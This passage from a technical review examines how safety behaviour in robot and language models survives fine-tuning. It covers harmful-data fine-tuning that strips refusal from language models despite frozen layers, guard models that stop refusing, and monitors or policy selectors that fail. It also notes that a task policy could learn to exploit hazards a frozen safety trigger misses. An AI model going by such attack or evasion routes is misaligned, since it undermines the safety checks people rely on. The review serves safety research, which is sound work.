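In one of Dalal and colleagues' tests, a two-armed robot had to move a plate carrying eight tomatoes onto a box. With Anchor-Align it placed the plate in every attempt, but on average only 60% of the tomatoes were still on it. In another test, the robot took a bottle from the hand of a person walking past. The reported score was how often it grasped the bottle, which rose from 50% to 70%. That score doesn't measure how hard the gripper closed or how close it came to the person's fingers.

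The simulated scenes in LIBERO also contain no people, so they can't test whether a policy still responds to one. As with the running robots, a better test would start with a policy that already obeys the safety rule. Engineers could then fine-tune copies of it with different parts frozen and count violations with a person, or at first a dummy, within the robot's reach. Fan and colleagues' checks work on recordings of unchanged tasks, so engineers could already use them to compare violations involving forces, tilts and disturbed objects before and after fine-tuning. Checking the distance to a person would require an additional measurement.

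## Searching for the weights that carry safety in large robot models

Freezing a whole block of a VLA freezes many weights unrelated to safety and may miss the ones that matter for it. If engineers could find the weights behind a safe behaviour, they could freeze only those and train the rest. Researchers first tried this on language models, where the safe behaviour is usually refusing a harmful request. Freezing the layers they found protects refusal against a handful of bad training examples but not against a hundred. In robotics, the VLAs that researchers have tested show little safe behaviour to locate in the first place.

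### Finding a safety direction

Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. To find the parts of a model responsible for safety, researchers compare its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They may look for single neurons or whole layers that respond differently to the two, or for a direction, a weighted sum of the activations that is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.

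Suppose a layer has only two activations. Harmful requests give (3, 1) on average and harmless ones give (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the safety direction lies along the first activation. Fine-tuning then moves the average for harmful requests to (1.5, 2), a change of (−1.5, 1) that is mostly along the safety direction. The first activation is now almost the same for both kinds of request, so later layers have little to base a refusal on. A penalty on changes to the first activation would resist this shift while leaving the second free to change.

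*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) looks instead for layers that carry safety, by comparing how far fine-tuning shifts each layer's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. In a model with seven billion weights, layers 15 to 19 shifted 25–50% more on the harmful ones. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) finds safety neurons, freezes them and switches off the most important ones, so that further training has to build safety into other neurons as well, which then serve as backups.

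### A guard model that stopped refusing

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) penalised changes along safety directions in three guard models, which are language models that screen requests before they reach another model. They fine-tuned each guard on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions.

The FW-SSR method finds 32 safety directions in each of several layers, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. During fine-tuning, it runs such prompts through the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original, and penalises the squared difference between the two models along each direction. Unlike Anchor-Align, it doesn't depend on the new task's data, so engineers could store images of people within the packing arm's reach and use them throughout fine-tuning.

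FW-SSR weights some directions more than others. Hossain and colleagues call these weights Fisher information, but their formula averages the squared activation along each direction, so the weights measure how active a direction is, not how much the output depends on it. The penalty also gets stronger when the task and safety gradients conflict, but each adjustment changes its strength by at most 2.5%. A run of about 190 steps has only nine adjustments, so the strength can't have risen by more than about a quarter.

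The table gives the share of 20 harmful prompts that each guard refused.

| Guard model | Original | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced Granite Guardian's refusals from 17 to none, while fine-tuning with the penalty kept 15. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the model produced incoherent text for all 20 harmful requests rather than complying with them, and its final activations were almost identical for harmful and harmless prompts. The penalty may have stopped the whole model from breaking down, rather than preserving safety in a model that otherwise still worked.

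LlamaGuard-3 probably scored low because the test checks for refusal phrases, while this guard normally outputs a label such as "unsafe". The results for WildGuard on a larger set of prompts are more convincing. With another model used as the judge, attacks on WildGuard succeeded 9.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% with FW-SSR. Hossain and colleagues measured safety and activations but not how well the guards learned the new task, and a penalty that prevented learning would also preserve refusal.

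### Freezing the layers where refusal returns

FW-SSR only discourages change, whereas Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested actual freezing on six language models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Then they used activation patching, copying activations from the original model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, to see what changed. Copying early layers' activations made little difference, but beyond a certain depth the copied activations brought refusal back. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this happened at about layers 15 to 17.

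Freezing every layer up to that depth did not preserve refusal. Lee and colleagues froze Llama's first 18 layers and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Refusal fell from at least 92% to at most 1%, and the other five models ended at 3% or less. When the team patched the new Llama model, refusal returned only at layers 27 and 28. The frozen layers worked as before, but training had changed the later layers so that they no longer turned the signal into a refusal. The packing arm's frozen head, by contrast, failed because training changed the layer before it.

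Freezing did help when there were few harmful examples. Llama kept most of its refusals after training on ten harmful examples but had lost them by 25. When 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset was harmful, the refusal rate stayed at 74–92%, but at 15% it fell to 8–14%. The location of the frozen layers also mattered, since freezing the same number at the other end of the network protected refusal less in the four models the team tested this way. For a robot, the comparable case might be a large set of demonstrations in which an operator occasionally moves too fast past a person.

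Counting refusals also understates the benefit. Even with 100 harmful examples, a separate safety classifier rated fewer answers as harmful when the layers were frozen. Many of the answers it rated safe gave a legal or ethical warning instead of refusing.

An earlier method, SPPFT, freezes a band of middle layers. Lee and colleagues froze the published bands in four models, and refusal rates still fell from above 92% to between 0 and 19%, no better than when they froze other layers. Freezing individual safety-critical neurons does not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks either, according to an earlier analysis cited in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026).

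One reason for these failures is that researchers can easily find a signal for harm that doesn't cause refusal. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probe still mostly worked after the model had stopped refusing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes on three models that had never received safety training scored 0.91–0.94, almost as high as the 0.95–0.98 for their safety-trained versions. The models had therefore learned the distinction largely in pretraining. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* also reports a gap between recognising harm and refusing it, this time within one model. After fine-tuning, a probe for whether a request was harmful still scored 0.98, while the score of a probe for whether the model would refuse it collapsed.

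### Safety and skill share the same directions

Even if engineers find weights that matter for refusal, the new task may depend on them too. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) provides the most direct evidence of this, from five Llama and Qwen models. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and split the result into directions ranked by size. Other researchers had treated the largest of these as the safety directions.

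They then fine-tuned the safe models on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the supposed safety directions. Keeping this part made the maths models better at maths, and the harmful models more harmful, than keeping the part along random directions. This suggests that the directions were not specific to safety, because safety-specific directions should have mattered mainly for the harmful training.

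In another test, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was maths. Removing the supposed safety directions from the weight change made the model less harmful, but no more efficiently than removing random directions, and it reduced maths accuracy more. The team also compared the weight changes from safety, harmful and maths training in pairs. The changes from safety and harmful training never overlapped the most, and in some cases they overlapped the least.

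These tests cover only linear directions in models of up to seven billion weights, so a more complicated separation might still exist. Their results are also compatible with FW-SSR's success, because a penalty can preserve refusal along directions that the model uses for other things, although it then restricts those things too.

Concentrated activations also don't establish whether a small set of weights carries safety. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on racist descriptions of faces, after which it gave harmful answers about unrelated pictures. Ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variation in its activations, yet neither pushing the activations away from the harmful directions nor retraining on harmless answers fully removed the behaviour. The calculation used all of the fine-tuned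 model's activations on the test prompts, not just the change from the original model, so some of the concentration may be unrelated to harm.

The directions that matter for safety can also change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theory of how an update that leaves safety alone at first can later damage it. Suppose x is how fast the packing arm works, y is how far it ignores people, both start at zero, and the reward is x + xy. At the start, changing y has no effect on the reward, so a check would find no conflict with safety. But once x reaches 0.5, each unit of y adds 0.5 to the reward, because slowing down for people loses more reward when the arm is fast. Early in training, y grows with the square of the time, so if the danger grows with the square of y, it grows with the fourth power of the time. The paper derives a fourth-power law under more general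 conditions.

Some methods preserve safety without searching for the weights that carry it. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing better training settings, such as a lower learning rate. A running average of the weights during training brought the figure to about 3%. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared EWC, model merging and several kinds of stored data. The best method stored harmful prompts with the safe model's raw output scores and trained the new model to reproduce those scores. Stored outputs also worked better than EWC on ACCRUE's simulated arms.

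### Danger signals and movement in three VLAs

A VLA has more parts that could store a behaviour. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) tackles the reverse problem, removing unwanted behaviours from OpenVLA. The robot still broke safety rules in 12% of tests when only the vision encoders were edited, 15% when only the projector was, 8% when only the language model was and 5% when all three were. Editing just the projector and language model gave 6%, so editing the vision encoders as well added little. If safe behaviours are spread out in the same way, freezing one part won't preserve them.

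In *Beyond Behaviour* (October 2026), Vo and Phung looked for signs of danger in the activations of three VLAs. They used 1,506 generated videos in which a household robot causes harm, for example by starting a kitchen fire or stabbing someone. They showed the models single frames, always with the instruction to complete the household task. For each pair of frames about a tenth of a second apart, they measured how unusual the change in activations was compared with changes in calm scenes.

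In the vision and language parts, this score peaked when the harm became visible. The action head responded less. But accidents also involve a lot of movement on screen. When Vo and Phung controlled for motion and changes in appearance, the effect in the vision and language parts shrank to about a third of its original size. They say the signal doesn't establish that the models recognise danger.

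They also reconstructed the scenes in simulation to see where the first predicted action would take the gripper. They scored the action by dividing the reduction in distance to the danger by the distance moved. For example, a gripper that moves 0.10 m and ends up 0.08 m closer scores 0.8. Any score above 0.5 counts as heading straight for the danger. On the larger set of videos, all three models mostly moved towards the danger. On the smaller set, two of them did, and the third moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often.

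The harm often happens where the robot is working, such as at a stove, so a robot that carries on with its task will move toward the danger. Vo and Phung didn't compare these movements with those in calm scenes, so they can't tell whether the danger changed the robot's actions. But the results show no sign of a reliable avoidance response that engineers could freeze.

Danger-related activations can still be useful at run time. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records a VLA's activations on sentences about many concepts, such as "gasoline", and finds a direction for each concept. When the combined score of the harmful concepts is too high, it weakens the strongest ones before the robot acts. This cut the success of attacks by more than 70% without retraining. Later fine-tuning could shift the VLA's activations, so engineers would have to check the directions again.

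### Where OpenVLA holds its goal

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested in November 2026 whether OpenVLA obeys a prohibition such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". They used ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so only the instruction tells the robot which task to do. The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and completed no task in the other 25. It succeeded 78% of the time with ordinary instructions, so adding "not" had no detectable effect on what it did.

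A probe could detect the word "not" perfectly in layer 4 and with 76% accuracy in layer 28. A second probe decoded the goal from the activations, but its output was nearly the same for "put the bowl on the stove" and its negation. As with the danger signals, the information was present in the network but didn't control the robot's movement.

Srivastava and Aqlan then used activation patching to find where the model represents its goal. They gave OpenVLA one instruction, replaced some of its activations with those from a different instruction for the same image, and measured how far the first action shifted towards the other task. A score of 0 means no shift and 1 means a complete shift.

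| Activations replaced | Layer 8 | From layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Words that differ between the instructions | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Last position of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.77 |

In the early layers, information about the goal is held at the positions of the instruction's words. Between layers 12 and 16, the model moves this information to the last position before the robot's action. Each layer applies the same weights at every position, so knowing where the goal is held doesn't tell engineers which weights within a layer to freeze. They would have to freeze whole layers, and the later layers that turn the goal into movement could still change.

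The researchers also could not necessarily control the goal where they found it. Adding a fixed vector at the instruction words in layer 8 made the robot do the other task in 12 of 18 runs. Fixed vectors and one-off patches in layers 12 to 20 failed to do so in all 158 runs. Later steps in producing the action could still use the unedited instruction.

OpenVLA's fine-tuning data for these tasks contained no negated instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning erased an ability to obey them. The experiment covers one model in one simulated scene, and the forbidden tasks were harmless. Still, freezing any part of this model would only have preserved a policy that ignores prohibitions. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction.

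### RoboShackles: training a VLA to stay still

In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for training VLAs to stay still in dangerous scenes. They took real images of robot arms and used an image editor to add hazards, such as a knife near a hand, a full pot of oil on a stove or an object at the edge of a table. They then used a video generator to produce the accident. The training set has 6,000 of these clips and 6,000 ordinary demonstrations, and another 1,200 dangerous clips are for testing.

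The team fine-tuned a VLA called WoG, which predicts features of the future scene to help it choose actions. They trained it to copy the demonstrated movement in ordinary clips and to stay still in dangerous ones. For the dangerous clips, a second training term also pushed the model's internal prediction away from the features of the accident. The team froze the vision encoder but left the language model and action modules trainable.

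Yin and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if any of the first six action values exceeded 0.01 at any predicted step. WoG's rate of unsafe responses fell from 98.92% to 9.67% with this training. The rate was lowest for scenes with a hand, at 0.5%, and highest for objects that might fall, at 18%. They also tested twelve other models without this training, and ten of them gave unsafe responses 100% of the time.

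The training cost WoG some general skill in simulation:

| Simulated test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google robot, scenes matched to real images | 73.7% | 64.1% |
| Google robot, varied scenes | 54.9% | 52.7% |
| WidowX robot, completed tasks | 46.9% | 43.8% |

The losses varied by task. In the matched scenes, success at picking up a drink can fell from 92.7% to 74.7%, while success with drawers rose from 50.9% to 63.0%. The paper's appendix text gives slightly different averages, including a small gain in completed WidowX tasks.

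The safety test counts even moving away from a hazard as unsafe, but staying still isn't always safe. An arm that has already put a pan on a lit stove may need to turn off the heat, and one moving towards a person has to brake. Yin and colleagues tested only predicted actions for still images and plan to add training on resolving hazards.

WoG may also have learned, in part, to stop when an image looks edited, because every dangerous clip started from an edited image and every ordinary training clip started from a real one. The test clips came from the same editing process, so they cannot rule this out. Testing WoG on unedited photographs of hazards and on edited images without hazards would help settle the question.

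Yin and colleagues report no test of whether the new behaviour survives further fine-tuning. Engineers could test this by fine-tuning copies of the safer WoG with different parts frozen, then repeating the test on the 1,200 clips. The safety training changed weights only in the language model and action modules, so freezing only the vision encoder would protect none of them. Engineers could also subtract the weights before safety training from those afterwards to get the exact changes, and use these to repeat Ponkshe and colleagues' separation tests on a robot.

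### Before freezing safety weights

A VLA for the packing arm would first have to slow down reliably when a person comes within reach. Engineers would then need evidence that this response depends on the weights they plan to freeze. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, they could fine-tune one copy with those weights frozen and another with the same number of other weights frozen. If both copies retain the behaviour equally well, the search hasn't found anything useful.

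The arm must also be able to learn the new task with the chosen weights fixed, and changes to the other weights must not override the safe behaviour. Problems are most likely if the new demonstrations contradict the old behaviour, for example by showing fast movements close to people. Engineers could remove those demonstrations, or keep the complete old policy available instead of trying to extract its safe part.

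## Keeping the old safe policy as an option during fine-tuning: FOSP

Policy expansion keeps the complete old policy, so engineers don't have to find the weights behind its safe behaviour. They freeze the old policy, train a new one beside it, and use a selection rule to decide which of the two controls the robot. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023) developed the method in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* because the first updates of fine-tuning can destroy useful skills. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) added a safety cost to the selection rule and tested it on simulated robots and a real arm.

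The robots committed fewer safety violations at the end of fine-tuning than at the start. However, the rule relies on learned estimates that keep changing during fine-tuning, and a method without a frozen policy was about as safe on four of the five simulated tasks.

### Learning from recordings

FOSP starts with offline training, in which the policy learns from recordings of camera images, actions, rewards and costs. FOSP first trains a world model on these recordings. This network compresses the images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state, reward and cost for a given action. The policy can then practise on predicted sequences of 15 steps without moving the robot.

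Two more networks, called critics, estimate the total future reward and the total future cost of an action. A third estimate, u, is the probability that the robot will eventually break a safety rule if it continues from its current state. Cao and colleagues call this the reachability estimate. Its training target is 1 in a state that breaks a rule, and otherwise 0.99 times the estimate for the next state. If a collision is certain in ten steps, u is about 0.90.

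The reachability estimate sets how much the policy cares about reward and cost in each state. During fine-tuning, the new policy makes an action more likely if this weight is positive and less likely if it is negative:

w = 10 × [(1 − u) × extra reward − u × extra cost]

"Extra" reward or cost is measured against what the policy would usually get from that state. Suppose an action brings 0.2 of extra reward and 0.1 of extra cost. When u is 0.1, w is 1.7 and the policy learns to take the action more often. If u rises to 0.9, w falls to −0.7 and the policy learns to avoid the action.

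### Choosing between two actions

During fine-tuning, the old and new policies each propose an action. Zhang and colleagues choose between them by expected reward alone. In FOSP, each action gets a score that also counts expected cost:

score = Q/Q_max − C/C_max

Here Q and C are the two critics' estimates. Q_max and C_max are the totals that the robot would collect if it received the highest possible reward or cost at every step. The rule then picks the old policy with this probability:

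P(old) = exp(score_old/α) / [exp(score_old/α) + exp(score_new/α)]

The temperature α sets how strongly the rule favours the higher score. The reachability estimate doesn't appear in the rule, so it affects the choice only through the actions the new policy has learned to propose.

Suppose a person steps within reach of the packing arm:

| Proposed action | Q/Q_max | C/C_max | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
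| Old policy: slow down | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| New policy: keep going | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The old policy gets control 95% of the time when α = 0.1, 57% when α = 1, and 50.7% when α = 10.

Cao and colleagues list α as 10. With that value, even an action with the highest possible reward and no cost would beat one with no reward and the highest possible cost only 55% of the time. They may have listed the inverse of α, because they also list a "temperature" of 10 for two other settings, which the formulas multiply by rather than divide by. If so, the example would match the α = 0.1 case.

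Even so, the rule would respond weakly to short collisions. With the paper's discount of 0.997 per step, C_max in a long episode is about 333 times the highest single-step cost. An immediate one-step collision therefore lowers an action's score by only 0.003. If two actions are otherwise equal, the rule would pick the safe one about 50.7% of the time after multiplying the scores by ten. If the code follows the printed formula, the old policy may be acting about half the time, whether or not there is danger.

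Reward can also offset cost in this score, even though the two are recorded separately to prevent that. If the new policy's action in the table had an expected reward of 0.95, its score would be 0.45, and the rule would select it over slowing down.

The paper is also unclear about how often the rule chooses a policy. The text describes a choice in every state, but the algorithm listing selects one policy and runs it for a whole episode. If the listing is correct, the old policy couldn't take over when a person appears halfway through an episode.

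### A frozen policy with changing inputs

When fine-tuning begins, FOSP freezes only the old policy's weights. The critics, the reachability estimate and the world model carry over from offline training and keep learning.

The old policy receives the latent state instead of the camera images, and each update to the world model can change the latent state for the same image. The old policy's behaviour can therefore drift, like that of the packing arm's frozen head.

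Cao and colleagues do not report testing whether the old policy's actions stayed the same. Engineers could check by saving some images from the source task and comparing the old policy's actions on them before and after fine-tuning. They could also keep a frozen copy of the world model for the old policy to use, but the robot would then have to run two world models.

### Five simulated tasks

The simulated robots had to reach a goal, press a button or push an object to a goal while avoiding hazards, and they received only 64×64-pixel images. In four of the tasks the robot was a "point" that turns and drives on a flat surface, and in the fifth it was a small car. The recordings for each task came in equal parts from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and a random policy, with 600 episodes in total.

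Cao and colleagues trained each method offline for a million steps and then fine-tuned it for half a million, with five random seeds. The baselines included SafeDreamer, which also uses a world model and a safety cost but has no frozen policy, and Recovery RL, which switches to a separate recovery policy when an action's estimated cost exceeds a threshold. The table shows average reward and cost per episode before and after fine-tuning.

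| Task | FOSP reward | FOSP cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | Recovery RL reward | Recovery RL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 12.7 → 19.2 | 1.5 → 0.02 | 5.4 → 12.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 → 18.1 | 9.5 → 2.1 | 8.9 → 10.7 | 10.2 → 4.5 | 5.4 → 6.3 | 10.3 → 2.8 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 1.3 → 10.3 | 17.8 → 0.12 | 0.4 → 3.8 | 24.8 → 0.5 |
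| PointGoal2 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 3.6 → 12.7 | 8.6 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 2.7 | 53.2 → 0.3 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 6.9 → 9.8 | 0.7 → 0.09 | 4.6 → 8.9 | 0.6 → 0.13 |

FOSP achieved a higher reward than either baseline on every task. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, had a higher average reward than FOSP (20.8 compared with 16.2), but its average cost was about 170.

FOSP's average cost was about half of SafeDreamer's, 0.54 compared with 1.01. The difference comes from the button task. On the other four tasks, SafeDreamer's average cost was slightly lower, so a robot doesn't seem to need a frozen old policy to reach a low cost on those tasks.

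Cao and colleagues also compared FOSP with two methods that learned for ten million steps entirely from live practice. CPO had an average cost of 51.8 and PPO-Lag about 28. PPO-Lag's cost was between 25 and 30 on every task, which suggests that its limit was set at about 25, as in Coursey and colleagues' experiments. FOSP's lower cost therefore partly reflects a stricter limit.

These results are weak evidence of whether FOSP preserves safety, because the old policy often wasn't safe. On PointPush1 it had a cost of 18.1 per episode, compared with 0.1 for the fine-tuned system. Late in fine-tuning, handing control back to the old policy would probably have been more dangerous than keeping the new one. The robots also practised the same task before and after the switch, so there was no separate source task to forget.

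PointGoal1 comes closest to testing whether fine-tuning preserves safe behaviour, because the old policy already had a low cost there. The cost rose from 1.5 to 3.4 after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, was still 2.7 after 50,000, and fell to 0.3 by 100,000. Keeping the old policy as an option therefore didn't prevent a temporary loss of safety on this task. On the other four tasks, the cost was below its starting level at every point that Cao and colleagues list.

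Cao and colleagues also moved a robot trained on PointGoal1 to PointGoal2, which has more hazards. Its cost started slightly above the level on the old task and soon fell. They didn't retest the robot on PointGoal1 to see whether it still avoided hazards there. When they completely changed how the scene looked, the robot struggled to recognise either the hazards or the goal.

### Removing policy expansion

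On PointGoal2, Cao and colleagues also tested a version of FOSP that fine-tuned the old policy directly. They conclude from the training curves that policy expansion makes the transition from recordings to live practice more stable. They give no final reward or cost for this comparison.

The test removes the frozen policy and the selection rule together, so it doesn't show which of them helps. It would be useful to add a version that chooses between the two policies with equal probability, since FOSP's rule may already be close to that. It would also help to log which policy was acting at each violation. If most violations happened under the new policy in states where the old one would have been safe, the selection rule would be at fault.

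### Three new tasks for a real arm

In the physical experiment, a Franka arm working within a 25 cm square on a table had to touch a target without touching the obstacles. It used a fixed camera and readings of its own position. The team recorded 200 episodes by steering the arm by hand, and in 50 of them the arm hit an obstacle. After offline training, they fine-tuned the policy for 40 updates on each of three new tasks. One task changed the shape of the obstacles, another changed the shape of the target, and the third added obstacles.

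| New task | Success before | Success after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 20% |

Each figure comes from 20 test runs. Over all three tasks, runs with a collision fell from 32 to 14 out of 60, a clear improvement after very little practice, but the arm still hit something in nearly a quarter of runs. The appendix describes FOSP as learning "with zero constraint violations" on the same tasks, which may be true of the pictured runs but doesn't match these figures.

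On the real arm, FOSP compares its method with SafeDreamer only through pictures of example runs, and it doesn't test a version without policy expansion. It also doesn't test the fine-tuned arm on its original task. The experiment therefore shows that the arm adapted to new obstacles, but not that the old policy made adapting safer or that the arm kept its earlier behaviour.

### When the selector picks the wrong policy

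Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, provide stronger evidence that a safe old policy may not protect the robot. They tested an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' policy expansion on simulated robots with a cost limit of 20 per episode. On three tasks, the old policy's cost was under the limit, but the expanded policy's cost was far above it.

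| Task | Old policy's cost | Cost after 100 updates | Cost after 500 updates | Old reward | Reward after 500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 11.0 | 119.7 | 39.9 | 166.0 | −4.3 |
| BallRun | 3.0 | 42.9 | 88.8 | 262.0 | −555.6 |
| CarCircle | 14.0 | 69.4 | 142.9 | 265.0 | −12.6 |

Always choosing the old policy would have been safer on all three tasks and earned more reward. On three other tasks, the final cost was lower than the old policy's. Part of the problem may be that Zhang and colleagues' original rule ignores cost, so FOSP's rule might have done better.

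Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to inaccurate critics. Most recorded actions have no cost, so a critic learns to predict almost no cost for familiar actions. Many offline methods also add an artificial cost to unfamiliar actions to keep the policy close to its data. To measure the resulting error, the team compared the cost critic's ranking of actions with their ranking by actual cost, using a correlation where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

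For actions from the recordings, the correlation was 0.17 on BallCircle and −0.43 on another task, CarRun. For random actions, it was about −0.25 on both tasks. So in three of the four tests, the critic tended to rate the more dangerous actions as safer. A selector that relied on the critic would often pick the wrong policy.

The Marvel method first retrains the critics on the recordings without the artificial penalties, which raised the correlations for recorded actions to 0.83 and 0.49. It then fine-tunes the old policy directly and quickly adjusts the weight given to cost whenever the robot is over or under the limit. By the end of training, the cost was at or below the limit on all six tasks. However, it could spike early on, and Marvel keeps no frozen copy of the old policy to fall back on when that happens.

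FOSP trains its critics differently, so these correlations don't directly apply to it. But Cao and colleagues found a related problem when they trained FOSP only on safe recordings. With no violations in the data, the world model learned to predict zero cost everywhere, and the policy became aggressive and often broke the rules. A selector using such a cost estimate would choose by reward alone.

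Critic errors are especially harmful in FOSP because the new policy learns from the same critics that the selector uses. If the cost critic underestimates the danger of reaching past a person's hand, the new policy learns to propose that movement and the selector gives it a good score. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) suggests a partial remedy for cost estimates in offline training. It trains several cost critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their disagreement, so an action counts as more dangerous the more they disagree about it.

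Another option is to discard the old critics. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the old policy but briefly train a new reward critic before fine-tuning. Doing this with a cost critic would be riskier, because a new one cannot predict danger until it has been trained on data on violations.

### Freezing the trigger as well

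*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents FARL, a method for robot arms that freezes both the safe policy and the component that decides when to use it. Before fine-tuning, the team trains a recovery policy on demonstrations of how to get out of near-failures, and a world model on recordings that include failures. Fine-tuning then changes only the policy that does the task.

For each action that the task policy proposes, the world model predicts the risk of a failure over the next few steps, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the predicted probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and each step is weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total risk is 0 + 0.09 + 0.243 = 0.333. If the threshold is 0.2, the risk exceeds it and the recovery policy takes over, however much reward the proposed action would bring.

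Li and colleagues tested FARL on a real Franka arm, which had to push fragile objects, push while avoiding a moving obstacle, and play a ball game with boundaries. FARL reduced failures that needed human help during fine-tuning by 73.1% on average, and improved task performance by 11.3%.

Fixing the trigger prevents drift but also stops it from learning about hazards missing from the failure recordings. The task policy may even learn to exploit such a gap, because it can collect reward there without the recovery policy interrupting. Fine-tuning on a very different task would make this more likely.

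### Handing over before the cost limit

SOOPER, from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keeps updating its estimates but uses them more cautiously than FOSP does. The new policy may act only if this condition holds:

cost so far + pessimistic future cost < limit

The future cost is what the robot would incur if it took the proposed action once and then followed the old policy. SOOPER makes this estimate pessimistic by adding a margin that grows with the world model's uncertainty.

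Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25, the robot has already incurred a cost of 12, and the estimated future cost is 8. A margin of 3 brings the total to 23, so the new policy acts, but a margin of 6 brings it to 26, so the old policy takes over. The condition doesn't include reward, so the old policy takes over above the limit even if the new policy's action would earn more.

The condition also accounts for stopping distance, which SafeAdapt's one-step labels leave out. FOSP's rule only compares the two candidate actions. SOOPER's estimate should predict a collision early enough to block the action that would make it unavoidable.

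Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost under the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the real robot's behaviour always lies within the world model's uncertainty bounds, and that the old policy meets the limit under every version of the world that fits the initial data. In the experiments, they estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which may all be wrong in the same way.

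The new policy also learns when a handover is worth avoiding. In simulation, an episode ends whenever the old policy would take over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the old one would have earned from there. The new policy therefore gains from staying within the limit only if it can do better than the old one.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The old policy was learned in a simulator and took a cautious route. Over five runs of training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. In a simulated test on PointGoal1, it also stayed within the limit when the old policy was learned only from recordings, as in FOSP.

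## A fixed, verified controller beside a learning one: the SeC-Learning Machine

FOSP and SOOPER fall back on a policy learned earlier, on a robot or in a simulator. Engineers can instead write the fallback by hand from the robot's equations of motion and prove that it keeps the robot safe when it starts from a certain range of states. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), a different team from FOSP's, did this in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*. Their SeC-Learning Machine lets a policy learn on the real robot while a handwritten controller is ready to take over. In the runs they show, a walking robot stayed within its safety limits from the first episode, probably mostly because of the handwritten controller.

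### Two controllers and a monitor

The design follows the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the robot. A safe controller does something simpler, such as braking. A monitor checks the robot's state and switches between the two. Engineers only need to verify the safe controller and the monitor, however complicated the high-performance controller becomes.

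The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), calls the states where it can do so the recoverable region. If the safe controller just brakes, a state is recoverable when the stopping distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and braking deceleration a, is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

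In the earlier example of an arm that needs 0.25 m to stop, the monitor would have to reject "keep going" while the person is still 0.3 m away, because the next step would leave too little room to brake.

In the original Simplex design, the safe controller stayed in charge until someone re-enabled the other controller. Phan and colleagues added an automatic return, with a wide gap between the thresholds for switching each way so that control doesn't alternate rapidly. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, their simulated rover switches to the safe controller if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It switches back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

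### The safety envelope

In the SeC-Learning Machine, the learning policy is the student and the handwritten controller is the teacher. The monitor compares the robot's state with a safety envelope:

sᵀPs ≤ 1

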